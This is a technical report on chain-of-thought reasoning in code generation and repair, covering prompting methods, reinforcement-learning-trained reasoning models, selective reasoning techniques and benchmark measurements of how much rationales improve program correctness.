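# Chain-of-thought reasoning in code generation and repair: what it adds, whether it is faithful, and what smaller models learn from it

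## Background: rationales, programs and tests

Chain-of-thought reasoning is text in which a language model works through a problem before it gives an answer. In programming, the answer is a program or a correction to one, and the text before it may be a few lines of pseudocode, an explanation of a bug or several pages of trial and error. In this report, *rationale* means any such text. A *plan* is a short rationale that lists the steps of a solution before the code. A *reasoning model* is trained to write a long rationale, called a *reasoning trace*, before its answer. This training is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good outputs.

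Developers first became interested in rationales because models often solved more problems after writing them. They later also hoped that people could read a rationale to find out how the model had reached its output, and that smaller models could learn reasoning from larger models' rationales.

### How a model writes a program

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, and in code it may also be a bracket or a run of spaces. At each step the model takes in the task description and everything it has written so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, write the probability of a whole program as a product of these steps:

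$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})$$

Here *X* is the task description, *Y* the program, *y<sub>t</sub>* its *t*-th token and *y<sub><t</sub>* all the tokens before that one. If the model writes a rationale *C* first, *C* joins the text on which every token of the program depends. The process then has two factors, the probability of the rationale given the task and the probability of the program given both:

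$$P(C \mid X) \cdot P(Y \mid X, C)$$

This product is the probability that the model writes both that rationale and that program. The program's overall probability is the sum of these products over all the rationales the model could write.

Earlier text can therefore change later code, and *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation for why it might improve that code. A transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token, so the computation available for one token does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. Writing intermediate steps gets around this limit because a harder problem can take more steps. The model can also store a partial result in the text, such as the carry digit in a long addition, and use it later. Because a written digit is one definite symbol, small numerical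 errors inside the network are also less likely to build up.

Nye and colleagues called the space for these steps a scratchpad. In one test, they trained a model of about 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to predict what short artificial Python programs would return. It was right on 20% of the programs when it answered directly and on 41.5% when it first wrote out each executed line and the value of each variable. But on programs written by people, with only 374 tasks to train on, it was right on 5% with the scratchpad and 10% without it.

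### From a prompt to a trained habit

Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Prompts already commonly included a few solved examples, each with a question and an answer. The team inserted worked steps between the two, and the model followed the pattern by writing its own steps before answering. Its weights (parameters) did not change. With eight such examples, Google's largest model, PaLM, set a new record on a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Only models of around 100 billion parameters gained. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with ordinary prompts.

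The benchmarks in that paper covered arithmetic, common sense and symbol manipulation but not programming, so other researchers had to test whether the method worked for code. Wei and colleagues ran two controls on mathematics. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, and in the other it wrote the steps after the answer. Both versions scored about the same as no reasoning, which suggested that extra tokens alone did not account for the gain. The team also read 50 rationales that had led to correct answers and found two in which faulty reasoning had reached the right number by coincidence. They described a chain of thought as "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but left open whether the network was actually reasoning.

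The bare prompt has since lost most of its importance. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought productively. On problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, o1 ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors, and its predecessor GPT-4o ranked in the 11th. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then described a similar training method. Its first version, R1-Zero, had no worked examples to copy during reinforcement learning. For programming tasks, a compiler and a set of test cases checked the final program, and the model earned a reward if the result was correct. It earned a second reward for keeping its reasoning between set markers. Neither reward depended on what the reasoning contained. During training, the reasoning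 traces grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches.

Models of this type reason without being prompted to. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide for the successors of o1, advises developers against chain-of-thought prompts and warns that "think step by step" can make results worse. Guo and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt consistently lowered R1's performance. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) report in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default and that users can no longer turn reasoning off.

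A model may write out its working even when told to give only the answer, which complicates any comparison "with and without" reasoning. Ariel and colleagues measured this effect on competition mathematics using Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode off. Chain-of-thought prompting added 2.7 percentage points over asking the model for the answer alone. It added 16.0 points over answers that the experimenters began for the model and cut off after 16 tokens. Older estimates of the benefit of reasoning are therefore worth rechecking, because much depends on how the researchers obtained the direct answer.

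### What running a program can settle

Code is well suited to studying chain-of-thought reasoning because researchers can check a program without reading its rationale, by running it on test inputs and comparing the results with the expected outputs. They can therefore delete a rationale, shorten it or replace it with a false one, and measure the effect on the program's correctness.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made this way of scoring standard. Earlier evaluations had mostly compared a program's text with a reference solution. But very different programs can do the same job, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 small Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test runs the code on a given input and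 checks for the expected result.

The usual score is *pass@1*, the share of tasks that a single generated program solves, where solving means passing all the tests. Since a model may write a different program on each attempt, researchers often generate *n* programs for a task, count the number *c* that pass, and estimate the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would succeed:

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over tasks of } \left[ 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \right]$$

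For *k* = 1 the bracket reduces to *c*/*n*, so a task on which four out of ten programs pass counts as 0.4. The choice of *k* makes a large difference. Codex, the OpenAI model for which Chen and colleagues built the benchmark, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100 attempts, of which only one had to pass. Those figures are dated, but the measure is still in use.

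*Investigating the Transferability of Code Repair for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (Wong, Amayuelas et al., 2024) describes the standard loop for repairing generated code. A model writes a program, and the tests run. If the program fails, a repair model receives the task, the faulty program and the error message, then writes a rationale followed by new code. The loop repeats until all tests pass or it reaches a fixed limit on rounds.

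A model might be asked to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list, or `None` if there is no such value. Its first draft sorts the list and returns the second item from the end.

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-2]
```

This works on `[4, 1, 9]`, where it returns 4. It fails the following test:

```python
assert second_largest([5, 5, 3]) == 3   # the draft returns 5
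```

The model then writes a rationale:

> Sorting [5, 5, 3] gives [3, 5, 5], so the second item from the end is another copy of the largest value. The function has to remove duplicates before sorting the list. If fewer than two distinct values remain, there is no second-largest value and the function should return None.

And it repairs the code. In Python, `set(xs)` keeps one copy of each value.

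```python
def second_largest(xs):
    values = sorted(set(xs))
    return values[-2] if len(values) >= 2 else None
```

The new version passes, but how much that proves depends on the tests. Without the length check, the function would still have passed on `[4, 1, 9]` and `[5, 5, 3]` but crashed on `[7]`. Gaps like this have inflated real scores. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added tests to HumanEval, pass@1 fell by as much as 19.3% because some programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that functional tests also miss qualities that matter in practice, including security, readability and ease of maintenance.

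Even a perfect set of tests would not show that the rationale is right. The model could have written, falsely, that Python's `sorted` puts equal numbers in an unpredictable order and that a set stores its members from smallest to largest, and still produced the same repair, which would pass every test. A correct rationale would not prove that the model had used it, either. The function is a common exercise, and the model may have reproduced a familiar solution that it would have written after any explanation or none.

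### Teachers, students and the idea of transferable reasoning

Rationales also serve as training data. In *distillation*, a *student* model, usually the smaller one, trains on the outputs of a *teacher* model, which here are rationales, code or both. For the list function, one training example would contain the task, the faulty draft, the error message, and the teacher's rationale and repair. The student would learn to produce the rationale and repair from the rest, though the exact training objectives vary. Wong and colleagues built sets of around 400 such examples per programming language, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the teacher and models of seven billion parameters as students. They selected repairs whose code passed the tests, without separately checking the rationales.

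DeepSeek worked on a much larger scale. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), it trained several smaller models on about 800,000 samples curated with R1 and reported that they did better than small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning.

A teacher's rationale can also go straight into another model's prompt. Wong and colleagues call this "rationale-only distillation", but *supplied rationale* is a clearer term because the receiving model's weights don't change and the rationale helps only while it is in the prompt.

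Researchers often describe distillation as a transfer of reasoning. Wong and colleagues write of transferring "the ability to reason about incorrect code", and Guo and colleagues write that "the strong reasoning capability can be transferred to smaller models". These phrases condense a longer argument. The version below is reconstructed from remarks in several works, and none of the researchers named here states it in full.

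1. **Rationales improve code.** A model that writes or receives a rationale produces correct programs more often than the same model without one. For the list function, more of its repairs would pass.

2. **They do so through their content.** The remark about duplicates makes `set(xs)` a likelier continuation, and a row of dots of the same length would not. Jin and colleagues treat the rationale as a channel that carries information about the correct program. They express its value as *I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)*, the amount by which the rationale *C* reduces uncertainty (*H*) about the program *Y* for someone who already knows the task *X*.

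3. **Their content is the reasoning the model used.** The model wrote `set(xs)` because it had traced the failure to duplicates, and the rationale reports as much. In its announcement of o1, OpenAI put this forward as a condition: "Assuming it is faithful and legible", the chain of thought would allow people to "read the mind" of the model.

4. **A student trained on them acquires that reasoning.** After many examples of this kind, the student could find the cause of a failure in a function unlike any in its training data. It would have learned to diagnose, and would not merely have picked up the teacher's phrasing or a stock of common fixes.

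If all four hold, distillation teaches the student a way of solving problems, and people can see the student use it by reading its rationales.

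## Ways of making a model reason before it writes code

The earliest methods for making a model reason about code changed only the prompt. Later methods changed the model's training, and some of the most recent also control where in a program the model reasons. The list function from the previous section, which returns the second-largest distinct value, can illustrate how these methods differ. This time the model starts from the task alone, without a faulty draft.

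### Instructions and plans

The simplest method adds a sentence such as "Let's think step by step" to the task. The prompt contains no examples, so the model settles the form of the rationale. For the list function, it might write:

> To find the second-largest value, we can sort the list and look at the second-to-last item. We should also count repeated values only once.

The instruction doesn't specify how detailed the rationale before the code should be or where it should end, and early models handled this badly. *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested the phrase on code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's Codex. The model's pass@1 on HumanEval was 48.1% without a rationale. With the phrase, it was 18.0% when the model wrote the rationale and code in one go, and 50.6% when the model wrote the rationale first and received it back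 in a second prompt.

Jiang and colleagues' own method, self-planning, also works in two phases, but it specifies the form of the rationale. They argued that going straight from a description of what a program should do to code that specifies how is too large a step when a task combines several problems. Programmers usually outline a solution first, so the team had the model do the same.

The planning prompt contains eight sample tasks, each with a plan that the researchers wrote by hand, and then the new task. The plans follow four rules. They are numbered lists, and each step is one easily programmed subtask that starts with a verb. Steps stay at a high level: "Check if a number is prime" is a good step, but an account of which divisors to try is too detailed. The steps run in order, though they may contain conditions and loops. A plan for the list function might be:

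> 1. Remove duplicate values from the list.
> 2. Return None if fewer than two values remain.
> 3. Sort the remaining values.
> 4. Return the second-largest one.

In the second phase, the model receives the task and the plan and writes the whole program. The method uses only one plan, which the model generates by taking the most probable token at each step.

One HumanEval task asks for the *n*-th Fibonacci number that is also prime. When code-davinci-002 wrote the code directly, it copied the five sample answers from the task and then calculated ordinary Fibonacci numbers without checking for primes. With a four-step plan, it wrote a separate function to test for primes and called it from the main one. Self-planning raised pass@1 from 48.1% to 60.3% on HumanEval and from 49.8% to 55.7% on MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems. Some of the HumanEval gain came from having examples in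 the prompt, since a prompt with eight tasks and their code, but no plans, reached 52.6%.

A more conventional chain-of-thought prompt did hardly better than that, at 53.9%. To build it, the team had a model write detailed comments on the reference programs for the same eight tasks, and arranged the comments as numbered steps. Jiang and colleagues explain the small gain by pointing out that a detailed rationale and a program both describe a full solution, one in English and the other in a programming language. For the list function, such a rationale might read:

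> Convert xs to a set, sort it and store the result as values. If values has at least two items, return the item at index -2. Otherwise return None.

A detailed rationale matches the finished code almost word for word. A model that can write the rationale correctly has already solved the problem, and a model that would get the code wrong will probably get the rationale wrong too. On this argument, a detailed rationale leaves the task as hard as before, while a plan makes it easier by putting off the details. Other results from the same experiments fit this argument. Plans cut down to a few keywords scored 61.5%, slightly better than full plans, and expanding a plan into a detailed rationale before coding lowered the score to 56.4%. The argument is weaker if the model can check and correct a detailed rationale before writing the program.

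### Rationales built like programs

In *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) also found that ordinary chain-of-thought prompting helped little. It raised the HumanEval score of ChatGPT (a GPT-3.5 model from March 2023) by only 0.82 points over prompting with plain examples of tasks and code. Li and colleagues blamed the form of the rationale. In one of their examples, step 2 is "Iterate through the list of lists" and step 4 is "Iterate through the list", and the reader cannot tell which later steps belong inside which loop.

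A program has no such ambiguity. The computer scientists Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini proved in 1966 that three structures are enough to build any program: sequence (one step after another), branch (different steps depending on a condition) and loop (repeated steps). In structured chain of thought, the model has to write its rationale with these structures, after first stating the program's input and output. For the list function, the result might be:

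```
Input: xs: list of numbers
Output: second: a number or None
1: Set largest and second to None
2: for each x in xs:
3:     if largest is None or x is greater than largest:
4:         move the old largest to second, and make x the largest
5:     else if x is below largest and (second is None or x is above second):
6:         make x the second
7: return second
```

This outline is correct, but unlike the plan above, it leads to a program that goes through the list once without sorting it. An outline format that favours loops may make a model more likely to choose solutions that use them.

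The method uses two prompts. The first contains three sample tasks with outlines, the new task, and an instruction to write "a rough solving process" using the three structures, with details in ordinary language. The second contains the same examples with their code, the new task, and the outline the model produced. It also includes a warning that the outline may contain errors and an instruction to check it before writing the program.

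Compared with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, structured outlines raised ChatGPT's pass@1 from 53.3% to 60.6% on HumanEval, from 41.8% to 47.0% on MBPP and from 53.5% to 57.1% on a set of C++ problems. Codex gained about six points on HumanEval. When Li and colleagues kept the two prompts but removed the three structures, ChatGPT's HumanEval score dropped to 55.7%, so most of the gain depended on them. Removing only the statement of input and output lowered the 60.6% score by one point. Without that statement, one program meant to check a list for duplicates printed a message instead of returning true or false.

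The team also asked ChatGPT for pseudocode, which spells out more of the operations than an outline does. An outline might include the step "calculate the sum of the list", while pseudocode would give the loop that adds the numbers. ChatGPT scored only 55.2% on HumanEval this way. The result supports Jiang and colleagues' argument that outlines help when they follow the structure of code but leave out its details.

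The models that showed these gains date from 2022 and 2023. *SEER* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested the self-planning prompt on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a newer and much smaller model, and the model's HumanEval score fell from 88.4% to 84.1%.

### How test results produce long traces

A reasoning model needs no sample plans. Its trace for the list function might run:

> Sort the list and take the second item from the end. For [4, 1, 9] that gives 4, which is right. What about [5, 5, 3]? Sorted, it is [3, 5, 5], so I would return 5. The task says distinct, so that is wrong. Make a set first: {3, 5}, sorted [3, 5], and the answer is 3. Wait, what if the list is [7]? Then there is no second item and the index fails. Return None if there are fewer than two values.

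Here the model drafts a solution, works through some inputs by hand and changes the draft, all before the answer that counts. R1-Zero learned to do this without worked examples of reasoning, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes the procedure. For every training problem, the model wrote 16 outputs, and software scored them. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compared each output's reward *r<sub>i</sub>* with the rewards of its whole group of *G* outputs:

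$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The result, *A<sub>i</sub>*, is the output's advantage. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts at the list function pass, ignoring the reward for correct formatting. The passing attempts have a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the passing outputs more probable and those of the failing outputs less probable, with limits on how much the model can change at once. If all 16 attempts pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

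Training rewards the output as a whole rather than individual sentences. A question such as "What about [5, 5, 3]?" becomes more common if outputs that contain it pass more often than outputs that do not. An irrelevant remark in a passing output is also reinforced, but over many problems it should appear about as often in failing outputs, so the effects roughly cancel. Longer traces have room for more drafts and checks, so traces grow where these lead to correct answers. The developers capped outputs at 32,768 tokens at first and doubled the limit after 8,200 training steps, at which point both length and performance jumped.

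The reinforcement learning used no worked examples, but the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and on some web pages that contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's explanation is that the base model could already produce plausible attempts, and reinforcement learning picked out and strengthened the good ones.

R1, the version for general use, did learn from examples. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, since neither fault affected the reward. DeepSeek therefore had people rewrite some traces in a conversational style, used a language model to rewrite more, and trained R1 on thousands of the rewritten traces before its reinforcement learning. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or no pronoun, while R1 more often writes "I". *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this voice may lead users to trust the model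 more than is warranted, and states that the vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

Later work uses the same basic method. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, and outputs can be as long as 44,000 to 48,000 tokens. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an agent (a model that can open files and run commands) to rebuild functions they had removed from real codebases. The agent's success rate on new tasks of this kind rose from 35.0% to 44.7%. Its runs grew longer as it explored more of the code and checked its work in more varied ways.

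However, rewarding correctness does not always make responses longer. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a model had to write code that a proof checker would accept, and on one benchmark its average response shrank from about 3,950 tokens to 1,300 during training. The model could resubmit after a failure, and it improved most at recovering from failed submissions, so it may have had less need to check everything in advance. The source of the reward also matters. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested rewarding a model for its own certainty instead of using test results. Scores rose early in training, but then the outputs kept getting shorter and the model lost its ability to reason.

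The finished traces vary widely. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025) sorted traces by the actions they contain. The most common combination, found in only about 17% of traces, covers analysing the requirements, clearing up ambiguities, comparing solutions, writing code and reviewing it. On simple tasks, some models go straight from a plan to the final code. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) labelled 3,376 traces from two DeepSeek models using eight types of action, from understanding the task to reflecting on the result.

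### Choosing when and where to reason

Reasoning can also spoil a solution that the model would otherwise have got right. Gao and colleagues describe a task that involves writing a number in binary. Without a rationale, the model used Python's built-in function and was correct. After reasoning, it wrote a more complicated procedure that failed on zero. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to use reasoning selectively.

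Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs*, let the model's own probabilities decide. Their method, UnCert-CoT, pauses at the start of each new line of code, because the first token largely determines what the line will do. One of its two measures of uncertainty uses the probabilities of the two most likely tokens:

$$U = 1 - (p_1 - p_2)$$

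The other measure is the entropy of the model's predictions over its whole vocabulary, scaled to between 0 and 1. In the list function, the model might give `values` a probability of 0.45 and `return` 0.40 after the opening line. Subtracting the gap between them from 1 gives an uncertainty of 0.95. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the model writes several alternatives, each with a short rationale as a comment, followed by a line of code based on it. The method keeps the line whose tokens have the largest average lead in probability over the next most probable tokens. Below the threshold, the model just writes the most probable line.

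With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Base, a small open model, UnCert-CoT raised the share of HumanEval problems solved from 48.1% to 56.1%. The effect on MHPP, a set of 210 harder Python problems, is less certain. Zhu and colleagues report a relative improvement of 6.1%, from 24.7% to 26.2%, or about three problems. Elsewhere they give the starting score as 23.3%, which would make the gain six problems. When they set the threshold below 0.1, the model reasoned even where it was fairly sure of the next line, and did worse than with no reasoning.

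SEER, a system by Gao and colleagues, chooses between whole lines of reasoning. To create its training data, the model explores a tree of rationales for each of 10,000 problems. Each branch adds one step, and the last step is the program. A program scores 1 if it passes its tests and −1 otherwise, and each earlier step receives the average score of the programs that follow from it. For the list function, "Remove duplicates" would tend to score well and "Sort the list and take the second item from the end" badly, even though nobody judges either step directly.

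For some problems the model produces only correct paths, and for others only wrong ones, so the team creates the missing kind. To get a wrong path, they cut the task description to its first sentence partway through a path and let the model continue. To get a correct one, they show the model its failed attempt next to the reference solution. They then train the model on the correct paths to write steps, and on both kinds to predict a step's score. For a new problem, the model proposes some first steps and some complete programs written without reasoning, then uses the predicted scores to choose which to pursue.

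With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct, SEER increased pass@1 from 73.8% to 82.9% on HumanEval and from 18.5% to 23.8% on LiveCodeBench, which collects recent contest problems. When Gao and colleagues replaced SEER's scoring with random choices, the LiveCodeBench result fell to 18.6%, almost the same as the original model's result without reasoning. On MBPP, SEER used step-by-step reasoning for about two thirds of the problems and wrote code directly for the rest.

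Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Think Anywhere in Code Generation* that some difficulties appear only while the model is writing the code, too late for a trace written beforehand to address. With their method, Think Anywhere, the model still begins with a trace, but it can also pause at any token in the program, reason between two markers and continue. In the list function, it might write `return values[-2] if`, stop to work out what happens when the list has one value, and then finish the condition. Software removes this reasoning before running the code.

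Prompting alone did not teach models to interrupt their code with further reasoning. Jiang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on about 5,000 examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO on 14,000 programming problems. Passing the tests determined 90% of the reward, and including an opening reasoning trace and at least one interruption determined the other 10%. Average pass@1 over four benchmarks rose from 61.0% to 70.3%. The same model reached 68.4% after reinforcement learning with reasoning only at the start, so the interruptions added about two percentage points. They also reduced total token use, because the opening traces became shorter.

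The model tended to stop where its next tokens were uncertain, most often in assignments. But the reward favours an interruption in every program, however simple. Jiang and colleagues also found that many interruptions came at predictable places, such as directly after an equals sign.

### Three things a rationale might supply

A rationale might help by breaking the task into parts, giving the model more computation, or serving as a first draft of the code. One rationale can do all three, but each role leads to different expectations about what happens when someone changes the rationale.

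If decomposition is what helps, a short plan should be enough, and another model could supply it. In the self-planning experiments, code-cushman-001, a Codex model with 13 billion parameters, solved 34.0% of the HumanEval problems directly, 30.1% with its own plans, and 44.9% with plans from the larger code-davinci-002. It could evidently use a good plan without being able to write one. But the larger model's plans may have specified which algorithm to use as well as dividing the problem into parts.

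If reasoning helps by adding computation, meaningless tokens should help too, because every token adds some. Wei and colleagues' rows of dots did not help in mathematics, but the models of that time had not been trained to use them. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test on code in the Think Anywhere experiments. When they replaced the text of the interruptions with meaningless padding, pass@1 on LeetCode problems fell from 69.4% to 67.6%. They suggest that the model still did some reasoning inside the network as it processed the padding. However, the model trained to reason only at the start scored 67.3%. By that comparison, the padding preserved 0.3 points of a 2.1-point advantage and the words accounted for the rest, although differences this small could be chance.

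A first draft helps because the model cannot take back a token of its final program. In a trace, it can write `sorted(xs)[-2]`, try it on `[5, 5, 3]` and discard it, and only the version in the answer has to pass the tests. Many traces contain code before the final answer, sometimes a bare scaffold and sometimes a full implementation. Jiang and colleagues' objection to detailed rationales therefore applies less to reasoning models. Writing a full solution is no easier in a trace than in the answer, but the trace allows more than one attempt. When a model drafts its solution this way, most of the programming takes place in the trace, and the final answer may be little more than a tidied copy of the draft, including any mistakes the model missed.

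## How much the reasoning adds to correctness

A rationale's contribution to a program is the change in pass@1 when the rationale is present and everything else stays the same:

$$\Delta = \text{pass@1 with the rationale} - \text{pass@1 without it}$$

Isolating the effect of reasoning requires testing the same model weights with and without it, because a reasoning model and an ordinary one also differ in their training. The tasks must also be the same, since gains vary widely with difficulty. Repeated runs are needed because models usually choose their tokens partly at random. One changed result on HumanEval's 164 problems moves the score by 0.6 points, so a difference of two or three points can easily be luck.

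### One model with reasoning on and off

Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, met these conditions with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba whose reasoning can be switched on or off. They ran it five times in each mode on 866 Python tasks from three benchmarks. HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro extend the older HumanEval and MBPP by requiring the model to solve the original problem and then write a harder function that calls its solution. BugsInPy contains real bugs from open-source projects. For each bug, the model received the faulty code and, where available, the source of a failing test, and had to return a corrected function.

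| Benchmark | Tasks | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Runs with a significant difference | Median trace (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 164 | 71.1% | 76.5% | 2 of 5 | 3,318 |
| MBPP Pro | 374 | 68.1% | 69.5% | 0 of 5 | 2,221 |
| BugsInPy | 328 | 3.5% | 7.9% | 4 of 5 | 3,469 |

The team used McNemar's test to check for significance within each run. The test ignores tasks with the same result in both modes and measures whether, among the rest, reasoning fixed more programs than it broke by a wider margin than expected by chance. The gain on HumanEval Pro is about nine problems, which is hard to distinguish from chance in one run. But reasoning improved the score in all five runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the average gain is 2.3 to 8.5 points. On MBPP Pro the interval is −0.8 to 3.6 points, and reasoning lowered the score in one run. Reasoning more than doubled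 the number of bugs repaired on BugsInPy, but only from about 11 to 26 out of 328.

The same model gains far more from reasoning on harder problems. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) also compares Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, using one deterministic answer per task. Reasoning added 25 points on recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 30 on CodeContests, another contest benchmark. Across the seven open models in the study, it gave no consistent advantage on versions of HumanEval and MBPP with extra tests, or on BigCodeBench, whose tasks mostly involve calling the right library functions. One plausible reason is that a 32-billion-parameter model can already write most short functions directly, but has to find an algorithm before it can solve a contest problem.

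Reasoning also helped the Qwen models when they didn't have to write a program. CRUXEval gives a model a short Python function and asks it to predict the output for a given input, or an input that would produce a given output. Three Qwen3 models scored 34 points higher on average with reasoning. Nye and colleagues had proposed the scratchpad for this kind of task, in which a model works out what code does line by line.

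Turning reasoning off with a switch does not remove all of it. Twist and colleagues did this by inserting an empty trace, but the model could still write explanations in its answer. Ariel and colleagues' experiment on mathematics showed how much such working can shrink the apparent gain from reasoning. These figures therefore measure the value of a separate trace and may understate the value of reasoning as a whole.

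Huang and colleagues also tested three other reasoning models, and the models with longer traces were not reliably more accurate. On HumanEval Pro, all four models scored between 76.0% and 77.1%, although Qwen3-32B used about 3,300 tokens and the others about 2,400 to 2,500. On MBPP Pro, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 65.7% with reasoning, below the 68.1% that Qwen3-32B scored without reasoning. The models have different weights, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of trace length.

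### What half a trace is worth

Four of the researchers then divided 104 traces into 3,943 segments and gave each segment one of six labels describing its purpose. In code generation, models were choosing or developing an approach in 43% of segments, checking a candidate solution in 34% and working out what the task required in 17%. They typically moved back and forth between planning and checking. In bug fixing, models were locating the fault in 46% of segments and planning the repair in 37%, and they were checking something in less than 5%. These percentages are approximate because the two main annotators initially agreed on only 69% of the labels and the sample left out traces of more than 3,000 tokens.

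Huang and colleagues tested how much of a trace a model needs to write the final program. They took one trace per task from each of the four models, cut it short, and gave it with the task to Qwen3-32B, which wrote the program with its own reasoning turned off. As a control, Qwen3-32B also worked from the complete traces, and its programs were about as accurate as the source models' own answers. Keeping only the first half of a trace caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy for any of the four models on any benchmark.

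This does not mean that the second half is useless. In seven of the eight comparisons on code generation, programs from half traces scored slightly lower than programs from full ones. With Qwen3-32B's own traces on HumanEval Pro, accuracy fell gradually:

| Share of the trace kept | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| All | 76.8% |
| First 75% | 76.2% |
| First 50% | 74.2% |
| First 25% | 72.0% |
| None (average of the earlier runs) | 71.1% |

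By these figures, half of the trace preserved about half of the gain. The significance test was unlikely to detect a loss that small. On the same benchmark, McNemar's test had found a significant difference without the whole trace in only two of five runs, and here the team used a stricter threshold because they were making 180 comparisons.

Half a reasoning trace might be enough because it already contains the program. Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning for one HumanEval Pro problem before giving a 12-line function that finds the two closest numbers in a list. It used 1,541 of those tokens to draft code and 2,923 to revise it. The complete function appeared in the trace 211 tokens before the end, so a model that receives the trace only has to copy it.

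The team also tried cutting each trace shortly after the first complete function with a return statement, so what remained nearly always included a draft. If an early draft were all that mattered, these shortened traces should have worked as well as full ones. QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, scored slightly higher with them than with full traces on MBPP Pro (68.9% against 67.6%), but Qwen3-32B scored lower on HumanEval Pro (73.8% against 76.8%). Qwen3-32B had scored 74.2% with half traces, even though those were shorter on average. None of these differences is significant, but first drafts seem to account for part of the result, and Qwen3-32B probably also corrected some of its drafts later in the trace. A more direct test would be to delete the code from the traces and keep the prose, but Huang and colleagues did not run it.

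### Gains from rationales by stronger models

Jin and colleagues made a much broader comparison, covering five prompting methods, six models and 12 programming languages. The models were four versions of Qwen Coder, with 7 to 480 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-5. They wrote code directly, after an instruction to think step by step, or with a supplied plan, structured outline or long reasoning trace.

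| Condition | Writer of the rationale | Average pass@1, six Python benchmarks | Average pass@1, 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | 54.10% | 71.26% |
| Bare instruction | The model itself | 52.03% | 72.43% |
| Self-planning | GPT-5-Mini | 57.60% | 77.24% |
| Structured outline | GPT-5-Mini | 56.65% | 76.47% |
| Long trace | DeepSeek-R1 | 58.86% | 78.12% |

On Python, the supplied rationales added between 2.6 and 4.8 percentage points. The study's abstract gives an average gain of 5–12% for plans and outlines, which does not match the study's own averages of 3.5 points for plans and 2.6 for outlines. The traces added one or two points more than plans and outlines but used about ten times as many tokens (2,000 to 7,000, compared with 200 to 700).

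The effect of plans varied widely between tasks. On MHPP, the set of harder Python problems, plans raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 23.8% to 52.4%. On the basic problems of MBPP, they lowered the scores of four of the six models. Across the 12 languages, plans added about seven points in those with static types, such as Java and Go, where a compiler checks what kind of value each variable holds before the program runs. In languages without this check, such as Ruby and PHP, they added about five. Jin and colleagues suggest that a plan fits well with type declarations because it settles the interfaces between parts of a program early, but the experiment does not isolate that cause.

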